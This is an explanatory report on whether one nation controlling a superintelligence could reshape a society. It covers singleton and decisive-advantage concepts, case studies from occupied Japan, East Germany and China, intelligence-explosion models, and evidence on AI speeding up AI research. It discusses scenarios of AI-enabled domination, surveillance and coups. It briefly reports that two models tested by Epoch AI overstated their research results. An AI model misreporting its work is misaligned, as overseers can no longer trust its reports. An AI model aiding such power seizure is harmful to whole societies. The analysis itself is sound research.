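# Could a superintelligence controlled by one nation reshape an entire society?

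## What the scenario claims and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms humans in nearly every domain of interest. Some writers on AI and security hold that the first nation to control one could dominate its own society, a foreign one, or perhaps the entire world. In one possible case, a company in the United States or China builds a superintelligence a year or two before anyone elsewhere, and the government takes charge of it. Thousands of copies design weapons and break into foreign computer networks, and rival states cannot keep up. Other copies read citizens' messages, write most of the news they see, do the work of tax inspectors and police officers, and identify dissenters before they have met one another. Thirty years later, nobody inside or outside the country has managed to undo this. No such system exists today,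 and informed people dispute every step of the scenario.

US President Donald Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite this as part of a growing belief that the superpowers are already racing. They think such a race would be very dangerous and doubt that China has joined it, but they take the underlying fear seriously. States today live in what international relations scholars call anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above them. A state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could turn that anarchy into a hierarchy.

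### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. A system would qualify if it could take over the desk work of an accountant, a translator and a research chemist, and then learn a fourth job about as well as a good recruit. A chess program that beats every grandmaster would not, because it can only play chess. Rendall and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires AGI to match the most competent humans. Such differences contribute to the disagreement over whether AGI already exists, as a few researchers maintain. In late 2026, coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, do a large part of the engineering work of building new AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that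 public models complete, half the time, tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

The standard for superintelligence is much higher than for AGI. The usual definition, given above, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A system that outclassed every living mathematician but negotiated no better than an average diplomat would not meet it, nor would an AGI that only matched good professionals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper that models the choices of rival superpowers, limits its definition to "economically relevant" domains. These may or may not include winning over a hostile population, an important ability for reshaping a society.

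The political scientist James Fearon has asked how anyone can constructively define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Before modern medicine people could hardly imagine viruses, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. This is a fair reply about probability, but it does not remove the difficulty for detailed predictions. A definition that only compares a machine with humans cannot show whether the machine could find a hidden submarine or make an unruly country obedient, so each of those claims needs its own evidence.

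*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or, on Bostrom's account, a moral code that people everywhere follow and enforce. The United Nations does not qualify, because it cannot tax its members' citizens or disarm their governments. A state that rules its own people absolutely is not a singleton either if other sovereign states still exist.

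A decisive strategic advantage is what a group would need to found a singleton against the will of everyone else. In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) gives his definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. According to the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, the level required changes over time, so a technology able to conquer the world of the year 1000 might not be enough now. Domination also requires more than the ability to destroy, so a state that could destroy all its rivals but would be destroyed when they retaliated lacks a decisive strategic advantage. Grace adds that the copies of one AI might together outperform the rest of humanity and still not dominate anyone, because different firms and governments might each control some of them.

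One near case is the early Cold War, when the United States had atomic weapons it could deliver and the Soviet Union did not yet. Pimpale recounts in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that several hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up. The idea never got past a strategy exercise, and President Eisenhower balked at the expected death toll. Whether such a war would have brought world domination is guesswork, but the Soviet Union had recently recovered from a German invasion that took much of its territory, army and industry, so the loss of a few cities might not have defeated it.

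Pimpale concludes from cases like this that the definition should include the will to act. An actor would then have a decisive strategic advantage only if it had both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while its own development continued. Under this definition, a pathogen that would kill 99 per cent of humanity might give a terrorist group a decisive strategic advantage but would not give a democracy one. The amendment is realistic, but the evidence is easier to weigh when ability and will are separate premises, because ability depends mostly on technology and will mostly on politics.

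### The argument in five premises

In this report, "the leading nation" means the nation whose territory and government host the most capable AI, and "the affected society" means the society it would reshape. The argument needs five premises.

1. Lead: one nation reaches superintelligence well before others and stays ahead. Many who expect this expect an intelligence explosion, rapid AI progress that feeds on itself because AI does the research that improves AI.
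2. Control: the nation's government directs the system. The company that built it does not keep it for its own ends, no faction steals it, and the system does what its operators intend.
3. Advantage: the lead becomes power that others cannot resist, whether they are citizens, foreign armies or states with nuclear weapons to retaliate with.
4. Reach: that power extends to what people know and to how institutions work. Beating an army does not by itself change what a country's schools teach or how its courts decide.
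5. Use that lasts: the nation uses its power in this way, and the result endures.

In the extreme scenario, all five premises hold: one nation controls a superintelligence and uses it to remake a whole society's information and institutions, despite resistance and with lasting effect. This scenario can be no more probable than its least probable premise, which is one reason to treat it as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that would do very great harm.

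The premises are not independent, however. An enormous lead, for example, would make it easier for a nation to gain an irresistible advantage. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five premises has a 50 per cent chance of being true. If they were independent, the chance that all five hold would be about 3 per cent (one half to the fifth power). If they were either all true or all false, it would be 50 per cent. So two people can agree on how likely each premise is and still disagree widely on how likely the whole scenario is.

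### Its own society, a foreign one, or the world

People who discuss the scenario often slide between three versions of it, and the premises ask for different things in each.

| Premise | A government remakes its own society | A government remakes a foreign society | A government remakes the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Weak: rivals may be close behind if they do not interfere | Over the affected society and its protectors | Over every other state, indefinitely |
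| Control | By the government, or by a faction that has captured it | By the government | By the government |
| Advantage | Over citizens, courts, parties and the country's own army | Over the affected society's forces and its allies | A decisive strategic advantage |
| Reach | Into institutions the state already runs or regulates | Into media and institutions that others run | Into all societies at once |
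| Use that lasts | Must survive revolt, succession and foreign influence | Must survive resistance and outside help | Amounts to a singleton |

The domestic version does not require a nation to defeat a nuclear rival, and it barely requires a lead. Two governments with equally good systems could each remake their own country and leave the other alone. This case falls outside the extreme scenario, in which one nation is ahead, but people living under either government would notice little difference.

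When one nation controls a superintelligence, people inside that nation can also misuse it. Leaders who need fewer soldiers and officials to carry out their orders have less reason to fear refusal, and anyone who seizes the system also gains the means to rule. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home as well as keep foreign ones at bay.

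In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest separate agreements to address power between countries and power within them. Before anyone knows who will win, the United States and China could in principle commit to respecting each other's sovereignty and sharing the benefits, since each would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. Such a pact, if it held, would remove most of the concern about the foreign and world versions of the scenario, but it would not protect either country's citizens from a takeover at home. For that, they propose a domestic agreement that no small group may take complete control of the government. Both agreements have to be made early, because a winner would have no incentive to share.

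Bostrom lists what normally limits the damage when a single state goes bad: competitors overtake it, other states intervene, some of its people emigrate, and foreign ideas and inventions filter in. None of these limits applies to a singleton, because no other society exists outside its control. The domestic version is therefore the hardest of the three to make permanent, though it is the easiest to begin. A world order under one government would be extremely hard to establish, but once established it might face few threats.

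### From Good to *Superintelligence Strategy*

The idea was at first about machines and did not involve nations. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked on Alan Turing's code-breaking team in the Second World War, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good was hopeful about this and thought human survival depended on building the machine early. He also added the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later quotations often omit this condition, though Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes it.

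One danger discussed in Bostrom's singleton essay is that a single state, elite group or individual could gain a decisive technological advantage, from superintelligence or advanced nanotechnology, and use it to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources. Bostrom also suggested that surveillance and mind control might make a singleton permanently stable. But he also thought a good singleton could end arms races, and that some kind of singleton would more likely than not form eventually.

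In the 2014 book, Bostrom reframed this as whether one AI project would get far enough ahead of the others to dictate the future. According to Grace's summary, he observed that leading technology projects have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next, so the answer depends on how much AI improves in that time. He also thought that people who held a decisive strategic advantage would be less likely to form a singleton than a superintelligence in the same position, which counts somewhat against a scenario in which humans stay in charge.

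Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in a guest contribution to the same guide that new technologies usually spread before a small group can exploit them. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. This objection is strong when a company controls the technology but much weaker when a country does. The United States already produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so it would only have to triple its output to match the rest of the world combined, if output elsewhere stayed the same.

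Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, treated nations as the main actors in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the 20 to 30 years of military technology that separated the American-led coalition from Iraq in 1991, when the ground war lasted 100 hours. In a fast enough intelligence explosion, he added, a lead of months could be decisive. He also feared what superintelligence could do at home, where a dictator with obedient robot police and near-perfect lie detection would no longer have to worry about coups or uprisings. The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead can win battles, which supports the premise of advantage up to a point. It is not evidence for reach, because Saddam Hussein went on governing Iraq for another twelve years after the coalition destroyed much of his army.

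In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly", a distinction earlier writers had blurred. Subnuclear dominance would let a state subdue adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence. That might be enough to remake a foreign society that has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally. A strategic monopoly would also upset deterrence, leaving every rival at one state's mercy. They think a monopoly could support an unshakable totalitarian regime at home and give it leverage abroad. But they expect threatened states to sabotage any project that came close to a monopoly, and their main proposal rests on that expectation.

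### Where experts divide

It is hard to say how many experts share these writers' view, because the best overview of opinion is based on published statements, not a poll. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts into three camps. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over all others. Adherents of the extinction doctrine largely agree about the speed and strength of the technology but expect humanity to lose control of it. The replacement doctrine covers a looser set of views in which AI takes over much human work and speeds up science but leaves sovereign states standing, so its adherents in effect deny that any lead becomes irresistible. The camps overlap. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is cited as a source for the dominance doctrine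 and as an example of the replacement doctrine, and has also put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. The labels are not neutral, because Amadori, Behrens and their colleagues argue for international limits and work at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture. The domestic version of the scenario also fits badly into these camps, since it appears under dominance as a "snap coup" by whoever holds the system and under replacement as extreme concentration of power and mass manipulation. Someone who finds world conquest by AI absurd may therefore still have reason to worry about what a government could do to its own people.

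## What counts as reshaping an entire society

Governments change societies all the time. A new pension law, for example, alters how millions of people plan their lives, but people don't usually call it domination. Testing the scenario first requires defining how deep and widespread a change must be to count as reshaping an entire society.

### Four depths and three measures

Suppose a government wants to end elections. It can start by changing outward behaviour. With enough police on the streets, rallies stop and posters come down, whatever people think in private. A deeper change reaches laws and institutions, so that parliament has repealed the electoral law and the electoral commission no longer exists. Beliefs, meaning what people take to be true, have changed if most citizens now think the old elections were rigged. Values, meaning what people want or consider right, have changed if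 most citizens know the old elections were honest and could bring them back, but don't want to.

Whether a government has reshaped an entire society depends on the depth of the change, the share of the population affected, the resistance the government overcame, and how long the change lasted. Depth alone is not enough, since a sect can transform its members' values without affecting the rest of the country. Resistance matters because people often change willingly, and a government that gives them what they already wanted has shown little power over them.

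The extreme scenario requires new institutions across the whole territory and a change in what most adults believe about public affairs. The government has to achieve this against organised opponents who can fight back through, for example, parties, courts, an army or a foreign ally. The result has to last at least thirty years. That figure is a convention, but by then a generation has grown up under the new order and the leaders who began it have mostly gone.

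The scenario does not require a change in values. A government with enough police and enough control over the news can rule people who would prefer something else, though it has to keep paying for the police. The definition excludes a country where everybody obeys but hardly anybody believes the news, which is a drawback because people there might be no better off than people in a society that meets the definition.

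### Occupied Japan, 1945 to 1952

The occupation of Japan is a good first test because the occupiers wrote down their aims beforehand. Planning began soon after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. According to History Today's *After Hiroshima*, American analysts suspected that a feudal mindset had survived Japan's modernisation and left people too ready to obey, and they wanted the reforms to change it. The final policy, in the State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee's *Politico-Military Problems in the Far East* (1945), covered all four depths. Japan would have no armed forces or secret police. Laws that discriminated by race, nationality, creed or political opinion would be abolished. Militarism would be removed from the schools, as would any teacher who had been a career officer, and the Japanese would be encouraged "to develop a desire for individual liberties".

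General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation of Japan, pushed through most of the institutional changes in about two years. According to the U.S. State Department's *Occupation and Reconstruction of Japan, 1945–52*, his headquarters dismantled the army, barred former officers from political leadership and introduced land reform that favoured tenant farmers. Allied advisers more or less dictated a new constitution, which reduced the emperor to a figurehead, strengthened parliament, extended women's rights and renounced war.

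The occupiers also left much unchanged and reversed part of their programme. From the start, they kept Japan's powerful bureaucracy largely intact and used it to carry out the reforms. MacArthur tried to break up the *zaibatsu*, Japan's big conglomerates, but from late 1947 an economic crisis and the fear of communism made recovery the priority. The American command began purging leftists and rehabilitating prewar nationalists, according to Macmillan's *Understanding World Societies*, a history textbook.

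In *J.C.S 1380/15*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff directed MacArthur to govern occupied Japan through the emperor and through national and local officials. The State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee had explained that the aim was to commit as few troops and resources as possible. Even so, nearly 1 million Allied soldiers took part over the seven years, according to the Wikipedia entry *Occupation of Japan*, in a country of 78 million people. Japanese officials, police and teachers presumably did most of the daily work.

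Japanese conservatives disliked the reforms but had reasons to cooperate. The country had suffered enormous casualties and two atomic bombs, many people were angry with the militarists, and the Soviet Union or local radicals might have demanded even more. An essay for teachers from the Association for Asian Studies lists these motives and quotes Yoshida Shigeru, prime minister for much of the period, who said that the conservatives became "good losers". The reformers could also build on Japan's earlier experience of electoral politics. The RAND history *America's Role in Nation-Building* points out that men over 25 had had the vote since 1925, and that parties had competed for power with the army, the bureaucracy and the industrialists. This history conflicts with the U.S. Army's progress report *Occupied Japan*, in which MacArthur's chief of staff portrayed the Japanese as "docile by training"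 and without a political voice.

Japan has kept the constitution for 80 years without amending it. According to Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026), Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae wants to amend it and her coalition holds two-thirds of the lower house, but the coalition lacks a majority in the upper house and would then have to win a referendum. The main dispute is over Article 9, which renounces war and forbids armed forces. Sakaiya (2026) writes in *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era* that voters broadly support a defence buildup but disagree with the ruling party about the need to amend the article. Although the article's wording is unchanged, Japan follows it less closely than it once did and has Self-Defense Forces equipped with guided-missile destroyers. The constitution seems to have lasted because enough Japanese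 people wanted it. American pressure does not explain its survival, because by 1950 officials in Washington no longer feared a rearmed Japan.

Japan therefore scores very high on institutions, share of the population and duration, and low on resistance. The Japanese, whose country was in ruins, accepted the changes, and many welcomed them. The occupiers had also written that it was not their responsibility to impose a government the Japanese did not freely support, which is hard to reconcile with dictating a constitution. They handed back sovereignty in 1952.

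### East German attitudes after reunification

It is hard to tell how far the occupiers changed Japanese attitudes, because the whole country went through defeat, occupation and recovery together, leaving no comparison group. Germany comes closer to an experiment. The Allies split the country for reasons unrelated to Germans' views on welfare. One part lived under communism until 1990, and both parts have lived under the same laws since.

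*Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2006) compared East and West Germans to measure how communist rule had affected people's attitudes. It used about 11,400 responses from West Germans and 7,000 from East Germans, collected in 1997 and 2002 by the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that returns to the same households every year. The survey asked who should provide financial security for families, the unemployed, the sick, the old and people needing care. Anyone who answered "only the state" or "mostly the state" counted as favouring state provision. East Germans were defined as people who had lived in the East before reunification, wherever they lived when surveyed.

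In 1997, seven years after reunification, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely to favour state provision than West Germans of similar age, education, occupation and income. The gap was larger for people who had lived longer under communism. Among those born after 1975, who had lived under it only as children and young teenagers, the gap was 3 to 11 points, depending on the question. Among those born in 1930 or earlier, it was 21 to 49 points. About a quarter of the average gap reflected the East's poverty, because people in poorer regions gain more from public spending.

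Between 1997 and 2002, East German support for state provision fell by 2.3 to 6.9 points relative to the West. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that, if that pace continued, the gap would close 20 to 40 years after reunification. That now looks too early. When the panel was asked the same questions again in 2017, East Germans still favoured state provision more than West Germans did, and on most of the questions the gap had barely narrowed since 2002.

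Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, dispute that the two populations were comparable to begin with. They show that the regions on either side of the later border already differed before the war, that the war and the occupying armies treated the two sides differently, and that a fifth of the East's population, not a random sample, fled west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. If the people who left were the ones who wanted less government, the survey would show a gap even if communism had changed nobody's mind. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had partly anticipated this objection. They followed the same individuals over time and attributed about two-thirds of the narrowing to people who changed their answers, which would not happen if the gap came only from who had left and who had stayed. This is good evidence that migration does not explain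 the whole gap, but it does not show how much migration does explain, so the effect of communist rule could be smaller than the figures suggest.

East Germany comes closer to meeting the definition than Japan. With Soviet backing, its government replaced the institutions of a whole country, survived an uprising in 1953 and lasted about forty years. It falls short on beliefs, because the state controlled the schools, the press and its own television but changed the views of perhaps only one person in six on the role of government. It also had to build a wall to stop its citizens from leaving. The institutions eventually disappeared within about a year, though the changes in attitude lasted for decades afterward.

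### China's new politics textbooks

Forty years of communism combined schooling, propaganda and everyday habit, but Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, isolated one instrument, a set of textbooks. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced a new high school politics curriculum, province by province, with the declared aim of shaping students' outlook. The government wanted students to trust its officials and believe it respected the law, see China as a socialist democracy, be warier of free markets, feel part of one nation with the ethnic minorities, and care about the environment. The word "election" appeared twice in the old textbooks and 120 times in the new ones.

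Provinces switched to the new books in different years, which allowed a clean comparison. In a province that switched in 2008, students who entered high school that year used the new books, while those a year ahead used the old ones. The researchers compared the difference between these two year groups with the difference between the same year groups in provinces that did not switch that year. In a hypothetical case where trust in officials was 5 points higher in the younger group where the books changed and 1 point higher where they did not, the estimated effect of the books would be 4 points.

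In spring 2013 the researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, most of whom had left high school at least a year earlier. Those who had studied the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery less common, rated China as more democratic and were more sceptical of unrestrained democracy and free markets. The changes were usually about 10 to 20 per cent of a standard deviation, which is noticeable in a large group but hard to spot in any one student. In the median case, the books persuaded 8 per cent of the students who would not otherwise have held the government's preferred view. Earlier research put the figure for the American channel Fox News at 3 to 8 per cent.

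The government failed to achieve some of its aims. Students' sense of national and ethnic identity did not change significantly. If anything, their concern for the environment fell, perhaps because they saw environmental protection as a threat to growth. They bought fewer stocks and bonds, but their political activity barely changed.

The evidence mostly suggests that students did not merely repeat the approved answers. Their answers varied widely, and their trust in banks, foreign investors and non-governmental organisations did not rise along with their trust in officials. The sample is a weaker point, because only 18.6 per cent of Peking University's undergraduates responded. These undergraduates are also unusual, being better than most students at absorbing a textbook but probably more critical of the government. In a follow-up survey on paper of 347 students who had ignored the first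 one, the effects went in the same direction in 8 of 12 categories.

### How long it took, and how many people had to help

Deeper changes generally took much longer. MacArthur's headquarters replaced Japan's main political institutions in about two years, but only after nearly four years of planning and a war that had destroyed the old government's power to resist. China took six years to introduce one set of books in nearly all its provinces. The East German state had more than a generation to influence attitudes but did not change most people's views on welfare.

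All three projects also depended on large numbers of people who could deliberately slow them down. Chinese provinces could not start the reform until they had trained enough teachers. The government could print new books by decree, but its attempt to get several hundred thousand teachers to replace rote learning with discussion failed because they and their students still had a university entrance exam to prepare for.

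A superintelligence might make the largest difference here. If a government's AI systems did the teaching, inspecting and paperwork, it would no longer be limited by its need for willing helpers, but other limits would remain. Better teaching might not have made students care more about the environment if they thought protecting it would make them less prosperous. Pressure can also backfire, as it did when the United States tried to assimilate German-Americans in the early twentieth century, a case that Cantoni and colleagues mention. A later section covers experiments on AI persuasion, which bear on how far a more capable persuader could overcome such resistance.

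### Directed and undirected change

The industrial revolution changed Britain more than occupation changed Japan. Families left the land for factory towns, people began to work by the clock, and by 1851 about half the people of England and Wales lived in towns. Laws changed, as did the behaviour, beliefs and values of nearly everybody, and nobody has reversed these changes. Some people resisted, including the textile workers who smashed machines, but they lost. No one directed the change, though. Mill owners wanted profits, workers wanted wages, and Parliament mostly reacted to what had already happened.

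One way to tell directed from undirected change is to ask whether the result would have been different if the government had wanted something else. In Japan it would have been, because when Washington's priorities shifted in 1947 and 1948, leftists lost the occupiers' support and prewar nationalists regained it. In Britain, a government could hang machine-breakers and restrict child labour, but no minister chose an industrial society over some alternative. Many cases are mixed. The American government paid for the research behind the internet but did not decide how newspapers or courtship would change as a result, and other governments later took control of parts of the internet.

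The extreme scenario requires one nation to direct the change, so a very large effect of AI on society would not by itself confirm it. By 2040, AI might do most office work, children in a hundred countries might learn from AI tutors, and hardly anyone might read articles written by people. Firms in a leading nation might earn enormous profits, and some of that nation's assumptions might spread with their products. All of this could happen while several nations were equally advanced in AI, companies followed their own interests, and no government could steer the outcome. People who fear the extreme scenario and people who think it absurd can expect such a future equally readily, so its arrival would give neither group much reason to change its mind.

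Better evidence would resemble the evidence from China, where the government stated its aims in advance and attitudes shifted abruptly in the first year group to use the new books. For AI, this could mean that opinions or institutions change in the direction a government wants where it controls the systems, but not in similar places outside its control. The evidence would also have to show that opponents with the means to resist had tried to stop the change and failed. A government seeking domination might well keep its aims secret, and the evidence would then have to come mainly from where and when things changed.

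## Whether one nation could get far ahead and stay there

As of December 2026, the best American AI models are a few months ahead of the best Chinese ones, judging by public releases. Whether an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead like this into a very large one depends on how much AI speeds up AI research and on how easily rivals can copy the results.

### How AI research could feed on itself

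Researchers at AI companies improve models by thinking of ideas, writing code and running experiments. Once a model can do part of this work, the next model arrives sooner or is better, and it can do more of the work. This loop does not guarantee runaway progress, because each improvement adds to the research workforce but also uses up a good idea, and the remaining ideas may be harder to find. Progress accelerates if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Otherwise, the boost from AI gradually fades.

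Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a standard equation for the loop:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k is a constant. If the exponent r equals 1, capability grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time, and the curve reaches infinity in a finite time.

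The exponent reflects two drags on research that economists have long studied. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because they duplicate each other's work, and λ (lambda), which is at most 1, measures how much the extra labour helps. Ideas also get harder to find as A rises, and β (beta) measures how quickly. In this version of the model, A is the AI's efficiency, so the amount of AI labour is A multiplied by C, the available computing power. The speed of progress is then

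dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β)

where δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. If computing power stays fixed, adding up the powers of A gives r = 1 + λ − β. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β.

If λ were 0.7 and β were 0.5, to use invented numbers, r would be 1.2. Each doubling would then take about 13 per cent less time than the last, and if the first took a year, the curve would reach infinity in under eight years. If β were 0.9 instead, r would be 0.8 and each doubling would take about 15 per cent longer than the last. Nobody has measured β precisely enough to rule out either case.

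Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to actually reach infinity. One obstacle is that AI improves in steps, because somebody has to train and test each new model and perhaps build new chips for it. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time, and proves that capability can reach infinity by a finite date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough. In a toy example from the 1980s, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then use the faster computers to double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, until the speed becomes infinite after four years. Real chip factories could not keep up with that schedule. If generation times cannot fall below some minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential, which Ord considers the default form of an intelligence explosion.

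The time it takes to develop each new generation of AI also affects how much a lead matters. A rival three months behind is one generation behind if each generation takes three months, but thirteen generations behind if each takes a week.

### Why the loop might fizzle out

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI capabilities could keep growing fast for long. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that anyone who predicts sustained explosive growth needs very strong evidence, because fast growth so often levels off. He gives the example of a 1960 model that projected the world's population would become infinite in 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and its growth is slowing.

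Several of Thorstad's reasons concern research itself. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. The productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent vastly more on them. Bottlenecks also limit how much AI could speed up research. If AI could make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but could not speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process would be only ten times faster. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance.

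Ord's equation already includes the growing difficulty of ideas, so the disagreement is largely about whether λ exceeds β, and for how long. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems, citing the gap between what Alan Turing designed and what an average person could have designed. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when most of the easy ideas were still available.

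Thorstad's case is stronger against one nation staying far ahead than against it getting there. Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion that leaves AI several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but one nation could get well ahead with much less. A tenfold improvement that then levelled off would be compatible with nearly everything Thorstad says, and it could still give that nation a large lead. The lead would probably not last, since rivals could keep improving while the leader was stuck.

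### What AI has done for AI research so far

The most detailed evidence comes from one company, Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining its internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included.

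Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

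Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress requires labour to speed up about tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty. Progress comes from more computing power for training as well as better software, so software has to improve two to three times as fast. Software improvements require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has sped up, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easier ideas have already been found. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reads these figures as a sign that superintelligence could be close. A sceptic could also cite them, because on this account a tenfold increase in labour has only doubled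 the pace.

Whether a lead would last depends more on what happens after AI can do all of the research. Tom Davidson, who models intelligence explosions, now expects AI to reach that point sooner, but is much less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling in the pace of AI progress without faster growth in computing power counts against the strictest view of bottlenecks, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. He thinks it "could go either way" whether an explosion follows, and that full automation would make progress two to three times faster even without one.

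Anthropic's figures also show AI taking over research quickly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. However, the estimate relied on ratings by Claude models, and humans still supervised the work.

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind said it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. In late November, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, had credited recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) as a major factor in the company's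 recent gains. Both statements could be true, because AI might do much of the work while the work gets harder fast enough to keep the overall pace unchanged.

Models also still struggle to invent important new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

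These failures matter because most of the measured acceleration is in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, which makes it easy to train AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Choosing a research direction is one of them, and if humans still have to do it, it could become the slow tenth in Thorstad's example.

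### The size of the American lead

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, so that anyone can download and run the models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far these open-weight models trail proprietary ones by taking an open model's score on an index of benchmarks and finding when a proprietary model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by the same measure.

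Other estimates are somewhat larger. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap between open and closed models at about 4.4 months, based on METR's data. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, which matters more than most skills in a contest between states. The top open model in cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, is also Chinese.

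Direct comparisons of American and Chinese AI usually give the gap as a percentage of a benchmark score. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, that Chinese models trailed by 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3 per cent by October, though its publisher, China Daily, is a state newspaper. All these figures describe public models, and companies in either country may have better ones that they have not released.

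The United States leads China in AI by only a few months, despite a much larger advantage in computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, a ratio of about seven to one. Chinese companies partly compensate with more efficient methods, and they can rent computers abroad.

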